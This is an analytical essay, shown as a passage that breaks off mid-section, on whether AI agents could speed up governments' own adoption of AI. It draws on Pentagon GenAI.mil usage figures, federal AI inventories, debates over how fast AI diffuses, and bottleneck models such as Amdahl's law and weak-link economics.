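# Could advanced AI automate the state's own absorption of AI?

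## What it means for a state to absorb AI

Absorption is the process by which a state buys a technology, authorises it, installs it, staffs it and reorganises around it, until the technology changes what the state can do. This usually takes years. Artificial intelligence is an unusual case because much of the work of absorbing a technology is reading, writing, planning and programming, and AI systems can now do a good deal of that. Governments might therefore use AI to speed up their own adoption of AI. Whether that could work depends first on what counts as success, and then on what slows a government down.

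State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting a tax it has passed or fielding a weapon it has ordered. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a study of how American law oversees expert agencies, Caputo (2026) uses "capability" for nearly the same thing and divides it into processing information, coordinating action and implementing solutions. The division is useful because a government could get far better at processing information without getting any better at implementing solutions. Conversion speed is how quickly a gain in AI capability becomes a gain in what the state can do. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools, with limited human direction. A chatbot that answers one question and waits for the next is not an agent in this sense.

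People who write about AI in government often conflate four things: what AI systems can do, whether officials have access to them, whether officials use them, and whether the state can do more as a result. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI could help staff finish an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). If he is right, AI is capable of saving most of that time. But most Pentagon staff had no access to commercial chatbots at work until the department launched its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, about three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Use begins only when staff load the papers and ask for a draft. Whether the state can do more then depends on how they spend the 195 hours saved. The department gains capacity if they clear a backlog of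 audits, but probably not if they write longer reports.

A count of reports can miss a gain in what a given staff can do. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) records that Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, described a team that had lost staff and still delivered its report to Congress, which the team considered its best in five years. The gain made up for the smaller team, so the department produced one report, as before.

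### From firms to great powers

The idea of absorption comes from the study of companies. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm that does its own research also gains people who can judge other firms' results. Some of the necessary knowledge is about the firm's own procedures and who in it knows what, so the firm cannot simply buy it. A firm that doesn't invest in this ability early may later fail to notice discoveries it could have used.

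By that standard, the US government looks poorly prepared. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 federal job postings for technical staff since 2016, of which about 1,600 mentioned AI. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies disclosed an origin. Agencies can reasonably buy from contractors, but Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that they need enough knowledge of their own to tell a good product from a bad one. Caputo observes that the government is cutting its expert workforce just as it adopts AI.

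Michael Horowitz applied the question to armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required comparatively little reorganisation of the forces that acquired them. Carrier warfare required a great deal, and very few navies learned to fight with an aircraft carrier even though any navy could see what one was. His most telling case is suicide bombing, which costs almost nothing but which several long-established armed groups still did not adopt. AI models that a government can rent by the user look cheap by the standards of military hardware, at least for office work, so on Horowitz's theory the differences between states should come mostly from organisation.

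There is some evidence that the Pentagon lags in organisation. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI use. The office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). GAO's view was that filling the posts would help the department adopt AI faster rather than slow it down.

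Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) studies whole economies. Ding argues that the country that gains most from a technological revolution is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely, which may not be the one that first masters a new industry. A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors can use, such as electricity, and spreading it takes many people with ordinary engineering skills. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of science, especially chemistry. On Ding's account, the United States pulled ahead because it trained more mechanical engineers and put machine tools into more industries.

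None of these works applies directly to a civil service. A ministry that fails to absorb a technology seldom goes bankrupt, as a firm might, and a benefits office doesn't face enemies, as Horowitz's armies do. More important, people did the absorbing in all the historical cases, whereas the claim that agents will remove the delay assumes that the technology will do part of that work itself.

Rival states care about the delay because, if two governments can obtain models of similar strength, the one that absorbs them faster has an advantage until the other catches up. American officials, however, mostly talk about the supply of AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that for the United States to slow its AI development would be "unilateral disarmament" towards China, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported. In June, Michael was worried about electricity.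 He said the United States has the better chips and models, but China has the power supply and no local resistance to data centres. Both men may be right about supply, but if Ding is also right, a lead in models will give little advantage to a government that cannot spread them through its own offices.

### Three jobs an AI system can do for a government

AI can assist an official, perform a step of the official's work, or run the process of adopting more AI. The US Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, assists recruiters. When a recruiter asks which waiver an applicant needs, the chatbot answers from approved Army guidance, and the recruiter does the rest. A team from the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, working alongside soldiers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division, built an agent that does part of the work itself and cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's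 *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The same team's reporting tool for the football World Cup cut a task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the officer who leads the team, and each covers a single task. Among civilian agencies, the US tax service has agents that process requests, but a vice president of Salesforce, which supplies them, said they will neither pay out money nor make final decisions (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

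Using AI to adopt more AI is rarer. The nearest example is at the Pentagon, which is trying out agents that write the compliance documents for an authority to operate, the formal security approval that a US agency must give before a system may run on its networks (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley said in the same piece that this approval can take up to two years, long enough for a model to go out of date before anyone receives it. MeriTalk mentions another pilot, meant to speed up defence contracting. In both pilots, AI performs a step in a process that people still run. Neither is close to running the whole process, which would require an AI system to notice that an agency needed a tool, write the requirement, compare products, prepare the approval, connect the tool to the agency's records and change the work around it. An agent that shortened adoption would bring forward every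 later tool, including better agents, whereas one that shortens a cyber workflow saves time only in that workflow.

The word "agent" can also cover different kinds of system. Pentagon staff have built more than 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil using Agent Designer, which lets users who cannot program describe the agent they want in ordinary language, according to Kelly (2026), a vice president at Google, which supplies the tool. Some of these agents may pursue a goal over many steps, while others may be little more than a saved set of instructions, and the total does not show how many there are of each. A survey of federal technology executives may be a better guide, although its sponsor, ServiceNow, sells such systems. ExecutiveGov reported that 15% of respondents said their agencies had implemented agentic AI and 53% said they were exploring or piloting it.

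### Capability and use in late 2026

METR, an American research organisation, measures AI capability by the length of task a system can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. An office that pays pensions needs to succeed far more than half the time, and METR's tasks are tidier than most government work. Still, the horizon is growing quickly compared with the federal budget cycle, which Brookings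 says begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers. If the horizon doubles every four months, which is slower than METR's estimate for the period since 2024, it will grow more than twentyfold in that year and a half.

GenAI.mil is the best evidence that access and use can also grow quickly, even in a department with a workforce of 3 million. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the launch. Edwards reported that the platform had 1.7 million users by early July 2026, seven months after launch, and Fortune (2026) gave the same number at the start of September.

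It is harder to establish how the 1.7 million use the platform. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". In September James Mazol, another senior official, said that 1.7 million had used the platform at some point and that about half a million used it nearly daily, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*. It is far more likely that Michael was counting everyone who had ever logged in than that daily use fell by two thirds over the summer. A day after Mazol spoke, Stanley claimed up to 2 million users a week, a figure also in the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That is more people in one week than Mazol had counted since the launch, perhaps because his number, unchanged since July, was out of date.

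The volume of use suggests a small core of regular users. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that in May the platform had 1.3 million users and had processed 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user. If a tenth of those users had sent four prompts each working day since the launch, they would account for roughly all of the prompts. Not everyone came because the tool was useful. Glassman said that the department's leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil.

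For civilian agencies, the usual measure is the inventory of federal AI uses that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, compiles each year. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, more than double the previous year's 1,757, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings puts the rise at 69% because it starts from a higher 2024 total, which its percentages imply was about 2,130. Part of the growth came from changed reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, over a quarter of the total increase on Brookings' base, but its spokeswoman said that the agency had changed its reporting and that its actual use had not changed much, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

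The inventory also excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets the other agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf products in general terms, without listing each one. The total may therefore count a pilot with three users but miss a chatbot available to 10,000 employees. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had made a major chatbot available to at least that many, FedScoop reported. Among the listed uses for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% were in a pilot or had not yet started, roughly 9% had ended, and perhaps a third were in operation. Agencies marked 445 of all the listed uses as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. These are the uses that bear most directly on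 how the state treats people, and more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

Even a perfect count of users and uses would not measure conversion, because use can rise while output stays flat or falls. At a House hearing in July, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some of the AI and automation the Department of Veterans Affairs had pushed on its staff gave wrong information and slowed their work, according to ExecutiveGov. A count of users would still include the employees who struggled with those tools.

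Speeding up one task can also do little to shorten a longer process. Suppose, for illustration, that paperwork takes up half of the two-year security approval and agents do it ten times faster. The approval would then take a little over 13 months instead of 24, which is a worthwhile gain but far less than tenfold. If paperwork took up only a tenth of the time, the approval would still take almost 22 months. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the armed forces' supplies, waits two to five years for some weapon parts, its chief information officer said in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). He hopes AI will predict shortages early enough for the agency to order sooner. The agency first has to standardise working practices that differ between offices, and the number of GenAI.mil accounts wouldn't measure its progress on that.

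A measure of conversion would need to compare an outcome the public cares about, such as correct decisions on benefit claims or days without a missing part, before and after the AI arrived. It would also need the date when AI first became able to help. Glassman doubts that the Pentagon will get "cold, hard metrics" for all its gains, and compares the problem to working out what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with word processors. He is probably right about drafting and summarising. But security approvals have start and end dates, so the Pentagon could publish how long they took before agents began on the paperwork and how long they take now.

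## The argument that capable AI removes the delay

Some people who follow AI closely expect the delay in absorbing it to shrink or disappear once agents are good enough, because the agents will do the absorbing. No single author makes the whole argument for governments. Assembled from several authors and put as strongly as possible, it has five premises:

1. Most of the delay is skilled office work, such as reading, writing, analysis, programming and coordination.
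2. A government can bring in agents without meeting the same delay.
3. The agents can do the work reliably.
4. Governments will allow them to act on it.
5. The state still commands what results.

Therefore conversion speed tracks capability. When the models improve, what the state can do improves soon afterwards.

The argument allows for one slow start, as long as the first agents then speed up the adoption of every later system. A government might, for example, spend two years getting those first agents through purchasing and security approval.

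The argument needs all five premises. If most of the delay is waiting for a parliament to vote or a factory to deliver, faster office work changes little. If every new agent has to go through the usual purchasing and approval, the delay has only moved to an earlier point. If agents are unreliable, people have to check their work, which uses up much of the time saved. If agents may draft but not decide, their drafts still wait for someone to make the decision. And if a supplier can switch the agents off, or officials cannot correct them, the power gained may not be the state's. If each premise has a four-in-five chance of being true, and the five are independent, the conclusion has about a one-in-three chance. With the same odds for each premise, the real chance is probably higher, because officials are more likely to give powers to agents that have proved reliable.

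### Drop-in workers and skilled immigrants

The idea that agents can easily enter an organisation owes much to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company would take on much like a remote employee. It would join the company's systems, read the background documents, message colleagues, use the same software as everyone else and work independently for weeks to finish a project. The chatbots of the time took a lot of tedious work to adopt, because someone had to build software around them and change how people worked. A drop-in worker would need much less of this, since every company already knows how to take on a new employee. Aschenbrenner thought the economic gains might arrive in a jump, because firms would still be fitting weaker models into their work when the drop-in worker made much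 of that effort unnecessary.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) with skilled immigrants. AGI has no agreed definition, but Byrnes means AI with the general abilities of a capable person. People who expect slow adoption usually reason from earlier technologies, some of which took decades to spread. Byrnes points out that experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants start contributing almost at once, and he expects AGI to be able to do whatever they do. The disagreement is partly about which base rate to use, meaning how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases. Forecasters who treat AGI as a technology will expect adoption to take decades, while those who treat it as a new arrival in the labour market may expect months.

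In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, quotes Byrnes and goes further. He calls the usual story about slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for not admitting that the models cannot yet do the work. He argues that a firm would find a truly capable AI easier to take on than a person, because it could read the firm's messages and files in minutes. Employers also struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, but a firm that had found one good AI worker could run more copies of it. Since firms hire people all the time, Patel concludes that if they are not buying AI labour on a similar scale, the models must lack something. He thinks it is mainly the ability to learn on the job.

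Patel's view supports the argument in part, because he believes that capable agents would spread very quickly. But he also believes that present models are not capable enough for this, and that human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years. A government that agreed with him would prepare for fast absorption but not count on it yet.

Patel's main evidence was the low revenue of AI companies. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI revenue four orders of magnitude below what it would be if the models could match those workers. The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that the company's revenue was $9–10 billion in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put the annualised figure above $65 billion by the end of July. The $50 trillion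 in yearly wages that Patel mentioned in the interview is still nearly 800 times that one company's revenue. The growth fits Patel's view, since firms may have bought more because the models got better. But it also fits the view that firms were still learning to use models they already had, so revenue alone cannot show which view is right.

In the same interview, Amodei accepted about half of Patel's case. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". A single developer can start using a coding agent immediately, but a large company has to put it through legal, security and compliance reviews, set up accounts for everyone, and explain the purchase to managers further down. Some customers were keen enough to take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process. Amodei sells the product and has reason to make adoption sound easy, which makes his list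 of obstacles more believable.

### The Agentic State

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian et al., 2025) comes closest to making the argument for governments. Luukas Ilves was Estonia's chief information officer, and Manuel Kilian runs the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin. Their white paper covers ten areas of government and describes purchasing cycles that shrink to days and offices where AI agents handle all but the unusual cases. Civil servants would handle those cases, supervise the agents and set their targets. An agency might tell its agents to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days, or to process routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy. An office with a million claims a year could meet that accuracy target and still get almost 30,000 of them wrong. Whether that counts as reliable depends on how many claims the present staff get wrong, which the white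 paper doesn't report.

In a 2026 talk published as KuppingerCole's *The Agentic State*, Kilian argues that the delay is office work. He calls government a "bundle of workflows", such as benefit claims, licences and purchases, and says that he and the World Economic Forum have identified 70 central ones. He adds that government is mostly office, management and legal work, where research finds high potential for AI. This is good evidence of what officials do, but weaker evidence of why their work takes so long. An application that needs three hours of work may take two months because it spends the rest of the time waiting. Agents can clear a queue caused by a shortage of trained staff, but they can do little about the wait for a committee that meets once a month.

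His most striking example is Qatar, where he said an agentic system cut the approval of a building permit from 60 days to 120 minutes. If he is right, almost all of the 60 days was spent doing the work or waiting for someone to do it. He did not say which permits the figure covers or how it was measured, and he chose permits as an example of high-volume, low-complexity work. He was less hopeful about policymaking, because democracies depend on compromise and bargaining, and the best solution on paper may not be one people can agree on.

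The white paper takes two positions on how agents would enter government that are hard to reconcile. Ilves and colleagues write that agents can make sense of scanned documents, handwritten notes and mismatched databases, and so can work around broken processes before anyone has cleaned up the data. This is close to Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker. But they also want governments to rebuild their computing from the ground up, with digital identities for agents, new payment systems and a national store of shared data. Each of these is a large public project that would take years, and they say most governments are still a decade away from good practice in ordinary computing. Both positions could be true if agents bring modest gains without the rebuilding and large gains after it, but then only the modest gains would come quickly.

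The white paper is more cautious about permission and control. Ilves and Kilian ask when an agent's output becomes a legitimate public act, but do not answer. They want the rules, audit systems and off-switches to stay in public ownership, though governments would rent the computing power from the market. They also leave AI safety aside and give no forecasts or timelines. A later version, from October 2025, covers twelve areas, six of which are foundations such as the governance of agents, public finance and cybersecurity, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*. Ilves and Kilian thus describe what governments could build and do not claim that the delay will end on its own.

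### When the adopter has no competitor

Aschenbrenner, Byrnes and Patel write mostly about firms and the wider economy, where a new company can build itself around a technology and take customers from firms that never absorb it. But nobody can set up a rival tax authority, and Ilves and colleagues observe that governments seldom reorganise their agencies and almost never abolish them. An agency that never absorbs AI can therefore carry on for decades.

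Byrnes's comparison with immigrants also looks different when applied to the state. A skilled immigrant needs an offer from only one of thousands of employers. A national government is a single employer, and in the United States most civil service jobs are open only to citizens. An engineer who could start at a private company within weeks might wait years to become eligible for a federal job, however able she is. She might start sooner by working for a contractor, which is how the government already gets many of its AI systems. The comparison therefore suggests that entry rules can cause a long delay even when nobody doubts the newcomer's ability.

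Here too, Patel's explanation, missing capability, can account for only part of the Pentagon's long wait for a workplace chatbot. Better models may have helped persuade the department's leaders to launch GenAI.mil, but people outside the department had already found earlier models useful. The launch also shows an advantage a state has over a market, since one decision by its leaders opened the platform to the whole department.

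Governments do face other kinds of pressure. Armed forces have rivals abroad. ComplexDiscovery reports that Ilves and Kilian expect private intermediaries to fill the gaps if public services fall behind, and governments to end up with systems that others designed for commercial purposes. Kilian also thinks that people who use chatbots to write their appeals will force agencies to adopt AI agents to keep up. But a government under pressure may adopt a technology and still gain little from it. Ballesteros (2025) writes in *Learning as infrastructure* that in the early years of e-government, most administrations put their paper forms online without redesigning the services behind them.

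One proposal in the white paper would create some competition by having governments pay suppliers for each permit issued or enquiry answered, so that a better supplier could displace a worse one. This might work well for permits, but someone in government must first decide to contract out the work, perhaps against the wishes of the office that now does it.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that capability sets the pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limits. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for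 only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He adds that products have to be improved through use, which is why self-driving cars took decades.

One of their main historical cases is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the machines in place along the same drive shaft, which helped only a little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. A drop-in worker resembles the single large motor. It fits in easily because the organisation around it stays the same, including the order in which people sign things off.

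Someone on Aschenbrenner's side can reply that an electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an agent could plan the new workflow, write the software for it and train the staff. This is a good reply about design, and it is the main reason to doubt that AI will take as long as electricity did. But Narayanan's slides also mention that laws, institutions and norms may have to change. Agents can draft a new law in an afternoon, but the legislature still has to pass it. The online response *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how far AI could change human life, but credits them with a good point about slow diffusion, especially where safety is critical.

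In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make rejecting technological determinism one of their core premises. They hold that a technology's effects on society come from its interactions with people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. The claim that conversion speed tracks capability is the kind of prediction they distrust. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) are harsher about writers who treat AGI as a solvent for "the dross and cruft of human institutions". Some of what looks like cruft has a purpose. A consultation period, for example, gives people time to object, so a government that used agents to cut it from three months to a day would in practice abolish it.

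The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) reaches a similar forecast in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, although he is optimistic about the models. One of his arguments is that speeding up one part of a process makes the slow parts matter more. If AI produced good ideas for drugs at ten times the present rate, the number of new drugs would depend on how fast the regulator approved them. He also uses the "O-ring" model, in which the weakest contributor sets the quality of the whole. He expects that people will soon be the weakest contributors where they work with AI systems, and that much of the extra intelligence will be wasted. He guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point.

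A firm can answer the O-ring argument by removing the person from the process, but a government often cannot, because the law may require a person at that step. Cowen gives less support for his other claim about government, that it will be slow to adopt AI or to use it well. As proof, he invites the reader to sit in on a university faculty meeting. GenAI.mil suggests that he was wrong about the speed of adoption in at least one department, but he may still be right about effective use.

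Cunningham (2026), also an economist, thinks standard economic models support the opposite conclusion. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot, and finds that adding AGI to such models almost immediately produces effects without precedent in human history. Cowen expects these models to be unreliable about AI, so the two disagree about the method as well as the result. But Cunningham's definition doesn't cover the authority to act for a government. Almost anyone is physically able to sign a contract on behalf of the state, but very few people are allowed to, and an AI system doesn't acquire that right by becoming more capable.

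### Ten thousand flawless officials

Suppose ten thousand new officials start work at a national government tomorrow. They make no mistakes, know every statute and programming language, never tire and want no pay. But they have no security clearances, no budget and no authority to sign anything for the government. This assumes that their work is reliable, which is what people most often dispute about AI. How much would the government gain?

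Capable AI can do a good deal for the state on the first day. It can handle any task that needs only public information and ends in a draft, such as summarising the comments on a proposed rule, searching the regulations for contradictions, rewriting guidance in plain language or comparing the published prices of software. Its lack of signing powers matters less here than one might expect because, as Ilves and colleagues point out, interns, staffers and accountants already complete official work that a responsible civil servant then signs.

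The people who sign would soon limit the gain. A planning office whose files are public might have 400 staff who spend three hours preparing each application and 100 officials who spend 15 minutes signing each one. In an eight-hour day, the staff could prepare about 1,070 applications and the officials could sign 3,200, so the officials would have time left for other duties. If all the newcomers joined this office, it could prepare more than 27,000 applications a day but still sign only 3,200. Output would triple, a very good result for a planning office, but the staff preparing applications would have grown 26-fold. To increase output further, the officials would have to spend less time on each file, or the government would have to let someone else sign.

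Other work would hardly speed up. The newcomers could not open tax files, medical records or intelligence reports. They would know how to replace an old computer system that an agency still depends on, but could not log in to it. They could write an excellent tender for new equipment, but an official with the power to make contracts would still have to award it, with money the legislature had approved. If two ministries disagreed about who should run a programme, the newcomers could draft 20 compromises, but the ministers would still have to agree on one.

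The newcomers could also save some time by filling in their own clearance forms, drafting a law to give themselves signing powers and writing their own budget request. But the vetting agency would still have to make its enquiries, and could hardly let the applicants vet themselves. A government probably wouldn't deny access to ten thousand flawless officials for long, and in a war it might let them in within weeks. But it would first have to find out that they were flawless, which the example assumes. It would do so by watching how they handled small matters, and some mistakes, such as a wrongly refused pension, may come to light only on appeal months later.

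AI agents would have one advantage over these officials. Each person needs a separate security clearance, whereas a single approval might cover any number of copies of an agent, though the copies would all share any fault the approval had missed. In other respects agents would be worse off. They cost money to run, so they could not start work without a budget. A government can also appoint a person to a post that carries the power to sign, but the law seldom lets software hold such a post.

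## Cognitive, political and physical bottlenecks

The first premise, that most of the delay in absorbing AI is skilled office work, is true only if unlimited free expert labour would remove most of the delay. A delay that such labour would remove is a cognitive bottleneck, which exists because skilled reading, writing, analysis, coding or coordination is scarce or slow. A delay that would remain may be a political bottleneck, which exists because someone with a right to consent, object or decide has not yet done so. It may also be a physical bottleneck, which exists because construction, manufacture, real-world testing or moving things and people takes time. The test assumes that the experts have no legal powers, because otherwise they could include members of parliament, and parliamentary votes would count as office work.

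### Five hard cases

Before a US agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and give the public time to comment. Experts could write the draft and sort the comments, but the comment period itself is a political bottleneck, since it exists to give people time to object. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, the former White House technology official Jennifer Pahlka (2024) cites a GAO report that this process takes four years on average, and she expects consultations about government AI to take at least as long. That seems too pessimistic, because a 60-day comment period would take up only about 4% of the four years. Much of the rest is drafting, analysis and internal review, which AI agents could speed up, unless other people's agents flood the agency with comments.

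Applicants for a security clearance wait mostly for investigators to check records and interview people who know them. This bottleneck is cognitive, because free experts would clear the backlog. They could not make a former employer return a call, and an official would still have to decide whether to trust the applicant, but neither should take months. The bottleneck for an annual budget is mostly political. Agents might produce the estimates in an afternoon, but the agency would still have to wait for the legislature to vote.

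The two sides in a union negotiation disagree more often about who should bear a loss than about the sums, and one side may gain by holding out. Experts could work out the cost of every offer within seconds, but that would mainly help when the sums were in dispute. A legislature can also settle the matter in advance. In the ChinaTalk interview *Jen Pahlka*, Pahlka says New York has passed a law against changing a public servant's job because of AI. A department there that wanted agents to take over part of a job might have to wait for the legislature to change the law as well as for the union to agree.

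A data centre's grid connection involves all three kinds of bottleneck. Engineers study whether the grid can carry the load, regulators and neighbours may object, and then someone has to make the transformers and build the line. Unlimited experts would finish the study quickly, but the project would still have to wait behind other orders for transformers.

Paperwork can have physical bottlenecks too. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, gives the example of federal retirement files, which the US government keeps on paper, underground, in Boyers, Pennsylvania. An AI tool could extract the data from a scanned file very quickly, but someone would still have to find the file and carry it. Scanning the whole archive in advance would also be physical work, though the government would only have to do it once.

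The test therefore works better on single steps than on whole processes. It can also mislead, because an official who seems to be delaying a decision for political reasons may be doing so because nobody has explained the file to her properly. A good briefing would then end the delay.

### Why "most" is not enough

Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster. It goes back to Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 was considering computers that divide a job among several processors. Let p be the share of the total time that can speed up, and s the factor by which that share speeds up. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

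S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a government takes 300 days to bring a new system into use. Office work takes 180 of those days, and the other 120 are a fixed wait for votes, objections and deliveries. Here p is 0.6. If agents do the office work twenty times faster, the 180 days become 9 and the whole process takes 129 days, but speeding up the office work further can't bring the total below 120.

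| Speed-up of the office work | Days for the whole process | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| none | 300 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 210 | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 156 | 1.9 |
| 20 times | 129 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 122 | 2.5 |
| instant | 120 | 2.5 |

Most of the delay in this example is office work, so the first premise is true. The conclusion that conversion speed tracks capability is still false. Once agents are twenty times faster, doubling their speed again saves four and a half days out of 129. Office work would have to be about 95% of the original delay for a twentyfold speed-up to make the whole process ten times faster. The argument works only if the first premise is strengthened to say that nearly all of the delay is office work.

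That may be true of some processes. If Kilian's figures for building permits in Qatar are right, almost none of those 60 days was fixed. But the claim is plainly false of a budget. The fixed share has to be estimated from the records of each process, and an average across government would not mean much.

Faster office work can be useful even when the waiting time stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law (1988), which holds that people use faster machines to take on bigger jobs. A government could likewise have its agents prepare twenty systems at once. Each would still take more than 120 days, but all twenty would be ready together. This would increase state capacity if the fixed steps could handle the volume. Twenty comment periods can run at the same time, but a committee that hears one case a month would need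 twenty months.

The formula also leaves out the order of the steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a model in which each hand-over has a cost, so automating one step is more valuable if AI can also do the steps next to it. Much of the gain comes only once AI is reliable enough to handle a long chain of steps. Five signatures spread through a process would therefore reduce the gain more than five at the end, because each one breaks the chain.

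### Weak links

Weak-link models apply similar reasoning to output. An early one is the O-ring model that Cowen uses, which Michael Kremer built in 1993 and named partly after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model of this kind to estimate what AI would add to the American economy. They assume that doing a great deal of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. If machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

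(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where c is those tasks' share of total costs and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula is the same as Amdahl's limit, with shares of cost in place of shares of time. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the gain smaller still.

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI takes over all the work a person could do remotely from a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. They find that this would raise GDP by 18% if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which Jones and Tonetti take from earlier research. The right value for a government office could be different.

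*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the desktop computer to illustrate bottlenecks. The computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because she still has to decide what to compute. A planning office with excellent AI agents would still need someone to decide what the city wants built.

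Economists who expect more from AI have several answers to the bottleneck argument. Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, argues that AGI could by definition do everything people do, so any remaining human bottleneck shows only that AGI has not arrived. This is a good answer for tasks, but an AI able to do all of an official's tasks could still lack the authority to sign decisions.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks, whereas in practice inventors would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. Coey adds that AI may help people with tasks it cannot take over. Both points apply to government. A company could sell a tool that reduces a 900-page file to the three questions an official has to settle, shortening a step that the law reserves for her. The 120 fixed days would then shrink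 a little even if nobody changed the rules.

Naming a bottleneck is also easier than showing how much it limits progress. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note on AI research, Cunningham and a co-author list possible shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. However, a government department needs other people's permission to rearrange much of its work, whereas an AI company can rearrange most of its research process itself.

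### From code to releases

Software development has some of the best measurements of how a gain shrinks as it passes through a process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

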